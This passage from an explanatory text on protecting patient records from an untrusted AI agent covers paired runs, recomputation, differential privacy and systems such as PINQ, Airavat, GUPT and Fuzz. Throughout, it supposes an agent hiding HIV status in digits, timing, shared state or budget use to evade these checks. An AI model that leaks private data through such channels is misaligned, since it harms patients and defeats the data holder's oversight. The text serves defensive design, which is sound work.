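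A change proves this dependence, though the cause may be innocent, such as a command that drops patients whose HIV status is missing. A match shows only that the program meets the condition of non-interference for one pair of registries, and it is stronger evidence against some leaks than others. A hidden list of several hundred patients will almost certainly change when the column is shuffled. But suppose the program encodes one patient's status in one digit. If she is HIV-positive, the shuffle has a 90% chance of making her negative and so changing the digit. If she is negative, the chance of a change is only 10%, and the data holder would need 29 shuffles for a 95% chance of seeing one.

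Reversing everyone's status catches this leak in one run, whatever the patient's real status. It would miss a program that reveals only whether two patients have the same status, because reversing both leaves the answer unchanged. A shuffle would miss a program that reveals only the total number of HIV-positive patients. The data holder should therefore use several kinds of change.

The reversal also prevents a refusal from revealing a patient's status. With a single shuffle, the program that encodes one patient's status fails the test 90% of the time if she is positive and 10% of the time if she is negative. As in query auditing, an agent that learns of the refusal can infer a good deal about her. After a reversal, the program fails whether she is positive or negative.

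Other columns, such as a list of medicines, can reveal HIV status, so the data holder should shuffle all the fields the analysis doesn't need as one block, giving each patient another patient's complete set. Withholding those fields is still safer, so paired runs are mainly useful when the system gives every program the full records, or when the data holder wants to find out whether an agent tried to use the unneeded fields.

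Both runs have to use the real records inside the closed system, with both outputs held back until the comparison is finished. If the runs used dummy records, a program that behaves differently on real data would pass. A program that behaves well only in the altered run will usually fail the comparison, because its two outputs will differ.

Random numbers cause false alarms. Legitimate programs use them to fill in missing values or to estimate uncertainty, so two runs can differ even on identical records. The data holder can address this by using the same seed, the starting number from which the computer generates the whole sequence, for both runs. To check that this works, the data holder first runs the program twice on unchanged records. If the outputs still differ, the program has another source of variation, such as the clock, and the data holder returns it to the agent.

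If nobody can remove the randomness, the data holder has to run each version many times and compare how often each result occurs. Wang and colleagues describe a similar procedure for auditing software that is supposed to limit the effect of any one record. The auditor runs the software on two nearly identical datasets and uses the outputs to estimate its minimum privacy loss. Running a large model many times takes a lot of compute.

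Analyses of the secret field itself are the most difficult. Suppose the data holder has approved a comparison of readmission by HIV status. Of the 1,000 positive patients, 200 went back to hospital (20%), and of the 9,000 negative patients, 1,300 did (14.4%). Shuffling HIV status across all patients would change both rates even if the code leaked nothing. The data holder can instead shuffle HIV status among the 1,500 patients who went back, and separately among the 8,500 who didn't. There are still 200 positive patients among those who went back, so the rates in the approved table must not change. But different patients are now positive, so a hidden list of the positive patients would change.

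This works for tables because many patients are interchangeable. Hardly any two patients are interchangeable in a regression that uses exact age, length of stay and a dozen other variables, so almost every exchange would change the coefficients slightly. The data holder couldn't tell a legitimate change from a message.

### Recomputing the result

In that case, the data holder can have a staff member or another AI agent write a second program from the written definition of the analysis. Whoever writes it must not see the first program. Both programs run on the real records. Their results should agree after rounding, and any digit that the first program altered will show up as a difference. The data holder then releases the second program's table, so that nothing from the first program's formatting leaves the system.

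Writing a second program takes more work than doing a second run, and resolving disagreements takes even more. Programs written in good faith often differ because one counts readmission within 30 days and the other within 31, or because they treat missing values differently. The best model that Nixon and colleagues tested completed 75% of its data-cleaning tasks without a faulty variable. If two programs of that quality made independent errors, both would be faultless only 56% of the time. Most disagreements would then come from honest mistakes, but somebody would have to investigate to find out which ones did. That work would also make the published result more reliable.

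If the same model writes both programs, they can agree because the second repeats the first one's error, as happened with the 184 eyes in the pilot study.

| | Paired runs | Independent recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | One or more further runs of the same program | A second program, and time to settle disagreements |
| HIV status alters a digit in the readmission table | Found if the altered records change the digit | Found |
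| The field under study alters a digit | Found only if patients are interchangeable | Found |
| HIV status decides which model the program fits | Found if the altered records change the choice | Missed if the second program copies the choice |
| An honest error, such as 31 days for 30 | Missed | Found, unless both programs contain it |
| Two correct tables that expose a patient when subtracted | Missed | Missed |

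Paired runs are practical for every submission unless the programs take days to run. Recomputation probably isn't, so a data holder might recompute only a random tenth of submissions. A single leaky table would then have a 90% chance of not being recomputed. An agent that altered digits in 50 tables would almost certainly have at least one of them recomputed, but on average about nine would already have been released by then.

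## Limiting the leak instead of detecting it

Paired runs and recomputation both miss the two correct tables that expose the patient at clinic 9, and a reviewer that catches 90% of leaks still passes one in ten. The data holder can also limit how much any program could reveal, without working out what the program is meant to do.

### Fewer columns, digits and results

The easiest way to limit a leak is to withhold data that isn't needed to answer the question, which is called data minimisation. *Agents That Know Too Much* recounts that the designers of "Hippocratic" databases proposed attaching a purpose to each piece of data and checking it at every access. Some data warehouses now automatically generate a restricted view of their data for each declared purpose.

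The registry's own software can replace exact ages with the two age bands, replace the dates with a yes-or-no column for readmission within 30 days, and shuffle the rows. The program then receives only three columns: clinic, age band and readmission. It can't leak HIV status, because it never receives it, and it can't pick out the woman admitted on 3 March, because her row is identical to those of other patients in her cell with the same outcome. The three columns contain only the counts behind the 80 percentages, so even a program written to leak data can reveal at most those exact counts. Revealing them still matters for small cells, such as the three older patients at clinic 17.

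The drawback is that the data holder has now done most of the work. An agent studying why patients return to hospital would need dates, diagnoses and medicines. Each extra column is more data its program could leak and another way to single out patients.

The data holder can also fix the form of the result. If its software accepts only a table of exactly 80 whole percentages from 0 to 100, in a fixed order, there are 101⁸⁰ possible tables, so a program can send at most about 533 bits in one table, however it encodes them. But nine such tables could still carry the HIV status of everyone in the registry, so the data holder has to cap the number of tables too.

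These caps work against bulk copying but don't protect a particular patient, because her HIV status takes up a single bit, which fits in any useful table. Differential privacy instead limits what a result can reveal about any one person.

### The definition and the noise

In *Privacy Integrated Queries*, McSherry (2010) explains differential privacy from the viewpoint of someone deciding whether to take part in a dataset. Every result of an analysis is almost as likely whether or not the dataset includes that person's record.

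Let M be an analysis with a random element, and let D and D′ be two versions of the dataset that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, her record can make a result at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely. An exact count can't satisfy the rule, because a count of 31 is certain with her record and impossible without it.

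The standard remedy for counts is the Laplace mechanism. The data holder's software adds a random number x, positive or negative, with probability density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

The noise's density falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from zero. Suppose the true count at clinic 9 is 31 with the woman's record and 30 without it, and the software releases 40. The noise was then 9 if her record was included and 10 if it wasn't. At ε = 0.1, a noise of 9 is only 1.105 times as likely as a noise of 10. This is also the maximum ratio for any other result, because one person can change a count by at most 1.

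The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1. Across the whole registry, 1,500 patients went back to hospital, so an error of 14 is less than 1% of the count. At clinic 9, only about 30 did, so the same error is nearly half the count, and about one time in 20 the noise would exceed 30.

### What ε means for one patient

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a woman is or isn't in the registry's HIV study. A result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the reader's certainty can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Someone who starts from a 10% suspicion ends lower:

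| ε | Standard deviation of the noise on a count | Highest certainty, from even odds | Highest certainty, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

These limits hold even for a reader who already knows everybody else's records, and they apply to every membership test. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of outsiders can correctly flag at most 5% × e, or 13.6%, of members.

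The table is about whether someone's record is in the data. To learn a fact inside a record, such as whether a known patient was readmitted, a reader has to distinguish two versions of that record. Replacing one version with the other counts as one removal and one addition, so the limit is generally 2ε. For a single count, the limit is still ε because the replacement changes the count by at most 1.

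At ε = 10, the formula allows an attacker to be nearly certain, and rounding the noisy count to the nearest whole number gives the exact count more than 99% of the time. A service that offers differential privacy at that level guarantees very little, even if no actual attack on it would reach that certainty.

### One budget for many answers

Every answer can reveal a little more, but the data holder can keep a running total. By the simple composition theorem, which McSherry's system uses, the ε values add up, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The clinic 9 counts with and without the patients from 3 March each have an ε of 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Someone who starts at even odds on whether the woman was readmitted can therefore reach at most 55% certainty by subtracting one count from the other. The noise in the difference is about 20 patients, which hides a true difference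 of 1.

A hundred answers at 0.1 cost 10 by this rule. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total for long series, in exchange for a small allowance δ (delta) for failure. With it, the definition becomes

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and k answers at ε each have a total cost of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 answers at 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms, 5.26 and 1.05, add up to about 6.3. The square root appears because the noise makes some answers point towards the truth about a patient and others away from it, so they partly cancel. For fewer than about 35 answers at 0.1, simple addition gives the lower total. The allowance δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients, because a program that published the complete record of one randomly chosen patient in the registry would satisfy the rule with δ at about 1/10,000.

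Answers about groups that don't overlap can leak less about each person. Each patient is in only one of the table's 80 cells, so all 80 counts together can leak no more about a patient than a single count can.

The data holder sets a privacy budget, deducts each question's privacy loss from it, and refuses any question that would exceed what remains. This stops the reconstruction attack, which needs about 10,000 answers. Keeping the total privacy loss of that many answers at 1 would require noise of about 770 patients in each answer, even under the advanced composition theorem. That is far more than the 100 or so that defeats the attack.

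McSherry's system gives each analyst a separate privacy budget, so ten agents with a budget of 1 each could pool their answers and use a total of 10 on the same patients. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) describes a single budget for the whole database, which limits the total leak even if users cooperate. But once that budget runs out, the data holder can never answer another question about those records.

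### Why the program's intentions don't matter

Suppose an agent writes a program only to find out whether one woman was readmitted. The program can count the readmitted patients who match her age, clinic and admission date. The true answer is 0 or 1, and the system adds noise to it with a standard deviation of 14.

The program can return 1,000 if she was readmitted and 0 if she wasn't, to make the difference easier to detect. One person can then change the result by 1,000, so the system also multiplies the noise by 1,000. Haeberlen and colleagues use a similar example to explain why scaling up an answer doesn't help. The program can also make the last digit odd or even depending on her readmission, but the noise changes that digit too. The reader can't learn more about her by doing further calculations on the released number, because they don't use her record again.

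In each case, the protection depends on how much one record can influence the result and how much noise the system adds. Nobody has to recognise how the program tries to leak data, so the protection holds even if the program is a thousand lines long and written to deceive.

### What the limit leaves open

The formula covers one person's record at a time. Removing a family of five takes five steps, so the limit for the family is 5ε. At ε = 1, someone could go from even odds to 99.3% certainty that the whole family is in the registry. Similarly, if the system treats each hospital admission as a separate record, the limit for a patient with twelve admissions is 12ε.

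Facts about larger groups can still leak almost exactly. A program that is supposed to study readmission could instead count the HIV-positive patients and release a count of 1,000 with an error of about 14. Differential privacy permits this covert leakage because no single patient changes the count much. Even a much rougher figure for an individual clinic could harm its reputation.

Some secrets aren't about any individual. Suppose every record includes the confidential price that the hospitals pay for a medicine. The average price is the same with or without any one patient, and the noise needed to hide one patient's contribution to an average over 10,000 records is tiny. A program can therefore reveal the price without breaking the rule. The remedy is to withhold that column.

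The possible total across all patients is also large. Removing all n records one by one changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^(εn), so a result can carry up to εn nats about the dataset. A nat is about 1.44 bits. For the registry at ε = 0.1, the ceiling is 1,000 nats, or about 1,440 bits, more than the 533 bits in the table of whole percentages. Only secrets that many records share can come near this ceiling. For facts that vary independently from one patient to the next, the total is at most about nε²/2, here 50 nats. Limits on columns, digits and tables are therefore still worth having alongside the noise.

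### Who adds the noise

The guarantee fails if the submitted program adds its own noise. A dishonest program could leave the noise out, or replace it with encrypted patient data that looks just as random. It could also claim that one person can change a result by at most 1 when she can change it by 1,000. Even genuine noise gives no protection if the agent knows the starting number that generated it, because the agent can then subtract the noise. The data holder's system therefore has to generate the noise in secret and enforce the limit on how much each person can change a result. Three research systems do this, each giving the program's author more freedom than the one before.

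McSherry's system, PINQ, lets people write ordinary programs, but the programs can use the records only through PINQ's own operations, such as selecting, grouping and counting, and never receive a record. A program may select patients by any field, including HIV status, because removing one patient still changes a count of the selected patients by at most 1. Grouping doubles the privacy loss PINQ counts, because removing a record can remove one version of a group and add another. PINQ restricts joins because ordinarily one record could match any number of others.

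PINQ calculates the privacy loss from each query before running it. It has only 613 lines of code, so experts could check it once, perhaps with a machine-checked proof, instead of reading every program that uses it. But the agent has to write its analysis using PINQ's operations.

*Airavat* (Roy, Setty and colleagues) lets the code's author write more of the analysis. The submitted code processes one record at a time, and the data holder's trusted code combines the results and adds the noise. The author must declare in advance the range of values the code can return for each record. In one example, a shop's customers buy between 0 and 25 items a day. If dishonest code returns 1,000 when it finds Alice's record, Airavat replaces the 1,000 with a value inside the range, such as 12.5. The noise is large enough to hide a difference of 25. Airavat gives no warning when it replaces a value, because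 a warning would reveal that Alice is in the data.

The author must also declare the names and number of the results. Airavat sorts the results, removes extra ones and fills gaps with noise, so the code can't send a message by reordering results or leaving one out. In tests, analyses took up to 32% longer than on an unprotected system.

Limiting a person's influence can distort the result. In the earlier example of a clinic's 12 older patients, one patient accounted for 300 of the 340 days in hospital. If the data holder counts at most 30 days per patient, the total falls to 70. At ε = 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 42 days, which makes even that total nearly useless. The noise matters much less for totals over thousands of patients, but the cap still undercounts long stays.

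*GUPT*, by Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues, describes a system that accepts a complete program without any information about how it works. The system splits the records at random into blocks, runs the program separately on each block, and forces each answer into a declared range. It then averages the answers and adds noise. Each person's data is in only one block, so it can change only one of the answers.

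GUPT's standard method would split the registry's 10,000 patients into about 40 blocks of 250. If the program calculates the overall readmission rate, with a declared range of 0% to 100%, one block can change the average by at most 100/40 = 2.5 percentage points, and at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the data holder's software counted the readmitted patients instead, the noise would be about 0.014 points, or 250 times smaller. The approved table would be even less accurate than the overall rate, because each block has only about three patients for each of the table's 80 cells.

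In their own test of GUPT, Mohan and colleagues used a standard program that predicted which of 26,733 chemical compounds cause cancer. The program was right 94% of the time on the full dataset, but only 75% to 80% of the time under GUPT. It was right 82% of the time on a single block without noise, so most of the loss in accuracy came from the small blocks. A much larger dataset would reduce this loss.

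### Leaks around the noise

Noise protects only the number to which the system adds it. Haeberlen and colleagues found three other ways for a program to send out private facts, and showed that all of them worked against PINQ:

- **Running time.** A program can return zero for every patient but pause when it finds the record it is looking for. The released number reveals nothing, but the delay does.
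- **Stored state.** A program can set a shared variable when it finds that record, then return 1 for every later patient. One person now changes the count by much more than 1, so the noise is too small to hide her.
- **The budget.** A program can ask an extra question only if it finds the record. Anyone who can see the remaining budget can tell whether it did.

PINQ's developers had warned that it wasn't secure enough for real use, and had left a place in the software for a defence that nobody had yet written. Airavat protected the privacy budget by calculating how much of it a query would use before running the query. It also checked for attempts to change shared variables, but responded by declaring the whole query unsafe. The agent could learn a patient's secret from that refusal, as it can from a careless query auditor's.

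Haeberlen and colleagues built Fuzz to close these routes. Its programming language has no shared variables, and Fuzz calculates how much of the budget the code will use before running it on the data. It also gives the calculation on each record the same amount of time. If the calculation finishes early, Fuzz waits. If it takes too long, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value from the permitted range. One person can still affect only her own record's contribution, so the default values don't weaken the guarantee.

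The researchers tried five hostile programs. On an unprotected system, the presence of the target changed the running time of four of them by more than a second. Under Fuzz, the difference was below a millionth of a second for all five. On datasets of 10,000 rows, the size of the registry, three ordinary analyses took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long as on the unprotected system, but the slowest finished in 12.7 seconds. Other researchers later made the running time under Fuzz depend on the data by exploiting the fact that processors take longer to calculate with extremely small numbers.

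GUPT uses a similar time limit for each block, keeps the blocks isolated from one another and manages the budget itself. The registry has a simpler way to hide running times, since its agent doesn't need an immediate answer. The data holder could release every result at a fixed hour the next day, with a noisy default value for any run that hadn't finished, and keep the actual running times out of public logs.

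Later attacks exploited details that the mathematics leaves out. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) recounts Ilya Mironov's discovery that the noise can reveal the exact answer. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding noise to 30 can produce some long decimals that adding noise to 31 never can. A reader who sees such a decimal can rule out 31. Generating the noise in whole numbers from the start avoids this problem.

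*Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes attacks on Chorus, a differential privacy system that Uber released as open source. Chorus relied on a standard database, whose shortcuts for running queries faster can depend on the records. The researchers used the resulting delays and error messages to reconstruct millions of values perfectly, with a nominal privacy budget below 1. The privacy formula was correct, but it didn't cover everything an outsider could see. A data holder should treat time, errors, refusals and the remaining budget as outputs too.

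### Systems for language models

In 2025, Google described a system for learning how people use AI features without letting staff read their conversations. Inside a sealed hardware environment, a language model assigns each conversation to categories, such as its topic. The system then counts the conversations in each category and adds noise to the counts before anyone sees them. Google can change the model's instructions freely because the counting step limits what can leak. Even an instruction aimed at one user would produce only a noisy count, on which that user has very little influence.

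The registry could use the same arrangement for doctors' notes, with an untrusted model reading each note and trusted software counting the answers. This works well for questions with a fixed list of answers. It wouldn't make a summary in the model's own words safe to release, since nobody can say how much one patient's note might change the summary, or how much noise to add.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) allows short texts, but with a weaker limit. The system is for agents that handle emails, invoices and similar files. A trusted gateway keeps each protected file and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. Fixed rules produce the summary without a language model. They limit it to eight items per list and 512 characters per text field, not counting marks that show where the gateway cut something, and replace identifiers such as email addresses with codes. To send a file,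 the agent uses the reference number, and a trusted program checks the request before retrieving the contents.

In a test with 496 attempts to extract private data, 3.2% caused a leak through the agent's answer, its messages to other agents or its shared memory, compared with 94% without protection. Nearly all the remaining leaks were in the final answer. Keeping the full text away from the agent clearly prevented most leaks, but the summaries can still reveal a great deal. Ma and Schmid compared 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive detail. The summaries differed in 29% of the pairs, including every pair in which the detail was among the first eight items of a list or in the first 512 characters of a text, which is easily enough space for a diagnosis. Ma and Schmid's limit on exposure also grows with every summary the agent reads, and for the worst kinds of detail a single summary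 can use it up.

### Why a long agent session is harder

*Agents That Know Too Much* describes tracking a privacy budget over a whole agent session as an open problem. The difficulty is that agents ask many questions, and nobody knows in advance how many they will need. Adding up the budget used by each question is easy, even when each question depends on the previous answer.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and expects to ask 200 questions. If the shares simply add up, each question gets 0.005, which means noise of about 283 patients. The advanced composition theorem with δ = 10⁻⁶ reduces this to about 109, which would still ruin any figure about a single clinic. If the agent uses a larger share for each question and finds a mistake in its code halfway through, it may not have enough left to repeat the analysis. Testing on dummy rows saves some of the budget, but the agent will still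 have to ask more questions when the real records contain surprises.

Mohan and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem with a clustering method that improves its answer in repeated rounds. About 20 rounds were enough for their data, but PINQ required them to fix the number in advance and divide the privacy budget among the rounds. When they allowed 200 to be safe, the clusters became much worse. GUPT avoided this by spending privacy budget only on the final result. An agent that has to see intermediate results to decide what to do next can't use that solution.

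Mohan and colleagues also let users request a level of accuracy instead of choosing an ε. GUPT then used only as much of the privacy budget as the request needed, and in one test it could answer 2.3 times as many questions as with a fixed ε of 1 for each. It estimated how much was needed from a tenth of the dataset, which the researchers assumed was no longer sensitive, but a registry of living patients may have no such records.

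The budget would also have to cover an agent's other channels, such as its messages and stored memory, but current methods cannot satisfactorily assign an ε to free-text memory that an agent wrote after reading patients' files. The registry avoids much of this problem because its agent never sees the records. A hostile agent could still use up the shared budget on useless questions. Separate limits for each user would slow this down, provided that everyone's use still counted towards the shared budget.

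### Is the noise worth it?

Many practitioners of statistical disclosure control object that differential privacy is sure to damage research, while the attack it prevents is unlikely. It adds noise even to figures that nobody could plausibly use against a patient. The damage is greatest for small clinics and rare diseases, where patients may benefit most from accurate research. Ritchie's argument for "safe" statistics reflects the same priorities.

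The HIV study supports this objection. With a cap of 250 exact averages, a membership test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect only about 13% of typical members. Differential privacy at a total ε of 1 sets almost the same limit, but even with the advanced theorem, it would add noise of about 120 patients, or 12 percentage points, to each of the 250 counts. The noise would also protect unusual patients and guard against every other attack, including ones nobody has invented, but a researcher who needs only a modest list of averages would lose a great deal of accuracy in exchange.

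Supporters can reply that simple counts about many people lose much less accuracy. In the approved table, the average cell has 125 patients, of whom about 15% went back to hospital. If the number of patients in each cell is already public, the noise at ε = 1 adds an error of about 1.1 percentage points to that rate. The rate already has a standard error of about 3.2 points from chance differences between patients, so the noise increases the total uncertainty by only about 6%. The noise makes the cell for the three older patients at clinic 17 useless, but an ordinary minimum count would withhold that cell anyway. At ε = 0.1, the error would be 11 points and the whole table would be useless.

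The claim that the risk is remote also rests on how accredited researchers have behaved, which is weak evidence about an untrusted agent.

The registry could therefore give agents noisy counts under a budget while they explore the data, and have its own software calculate a few final tables exactly. Exact tables have no finite ε, so the formal guarantee would cover only the exploration. The registry would still need to apply minimum counts to the final tables and compare the tables with everything it had already released.
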